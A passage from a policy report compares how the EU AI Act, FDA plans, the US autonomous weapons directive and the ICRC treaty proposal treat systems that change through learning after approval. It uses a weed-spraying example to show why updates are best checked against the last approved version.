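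All these details come from the directive's 2023 text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants states to agree a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. One example it gives is a weapon whose functioning can change through machine learning after someone activates it. The ICRC argues that such a weapon may already be illegal, because the laws of war prohibit weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military target.

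A commander who uses an autonomous weapon can't choose the individual target, so they must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes during that time. If the weapon can revise its own target profile, the commander is approving strikes under a target definition that doesn't exist yet.

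The treaty proposed by the ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon that changed unpredictably in use, whoever had approved it. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit all others by type of target, duration, area and situation of use. These recommendations are a position on what the law should be, and they don't include an approval office or a schedule of tests.

### Comparing the four approaches

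| | Same target in a new guise | New target |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No new assessment if the provider planned and documented the change and its effect on performance | New assessment if the intended purpose changes and the first assessment didn't foresee it |
| FDA plans | Manufacturer makes the change after the tests in the approved plan | Outside the plan if the intended use changes, so back to the FDA |
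| US weapons directive | Retest, with senior review if the change is outside the earlier approval | The same |
| ICRC proposal | No learning in use that makes the weapon unpredictable | The same, with limits on the types of target |

All four allow people to update a system between uses. Under the EU and FDA rules, a system could also learn by itself within limits that someone has approved, so the outcome depends heavily on what they approve. In the leaf-width example, a regulator who approved only the procedure, "reset the typical width to the average of the sprayed plants", would have allowed the machine to destroy the crop. If the approval had also set a maximum typical width of 13 millimetres, the machine would have sprayed all 600 weeds and no crop plants from the second season onwards. To set that limit, someone would have needed to measure the crop's leaves.

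Gradual change also creates a problem for any rule that applies only to "substantial" modifications. None of the machine's updates moved the typical width by more than 2.2 millimetres, so a reviewer who compared each version with the one before might have judged none of them substantial. By the sixth season, the width had moved 8.4 millimetres in total. The American directive sets a better baseline by comparing a modified weapon with what the senior officials last approved. An operator can do the same without a regulator by checking each update against the last approved version instead of the most recent one.
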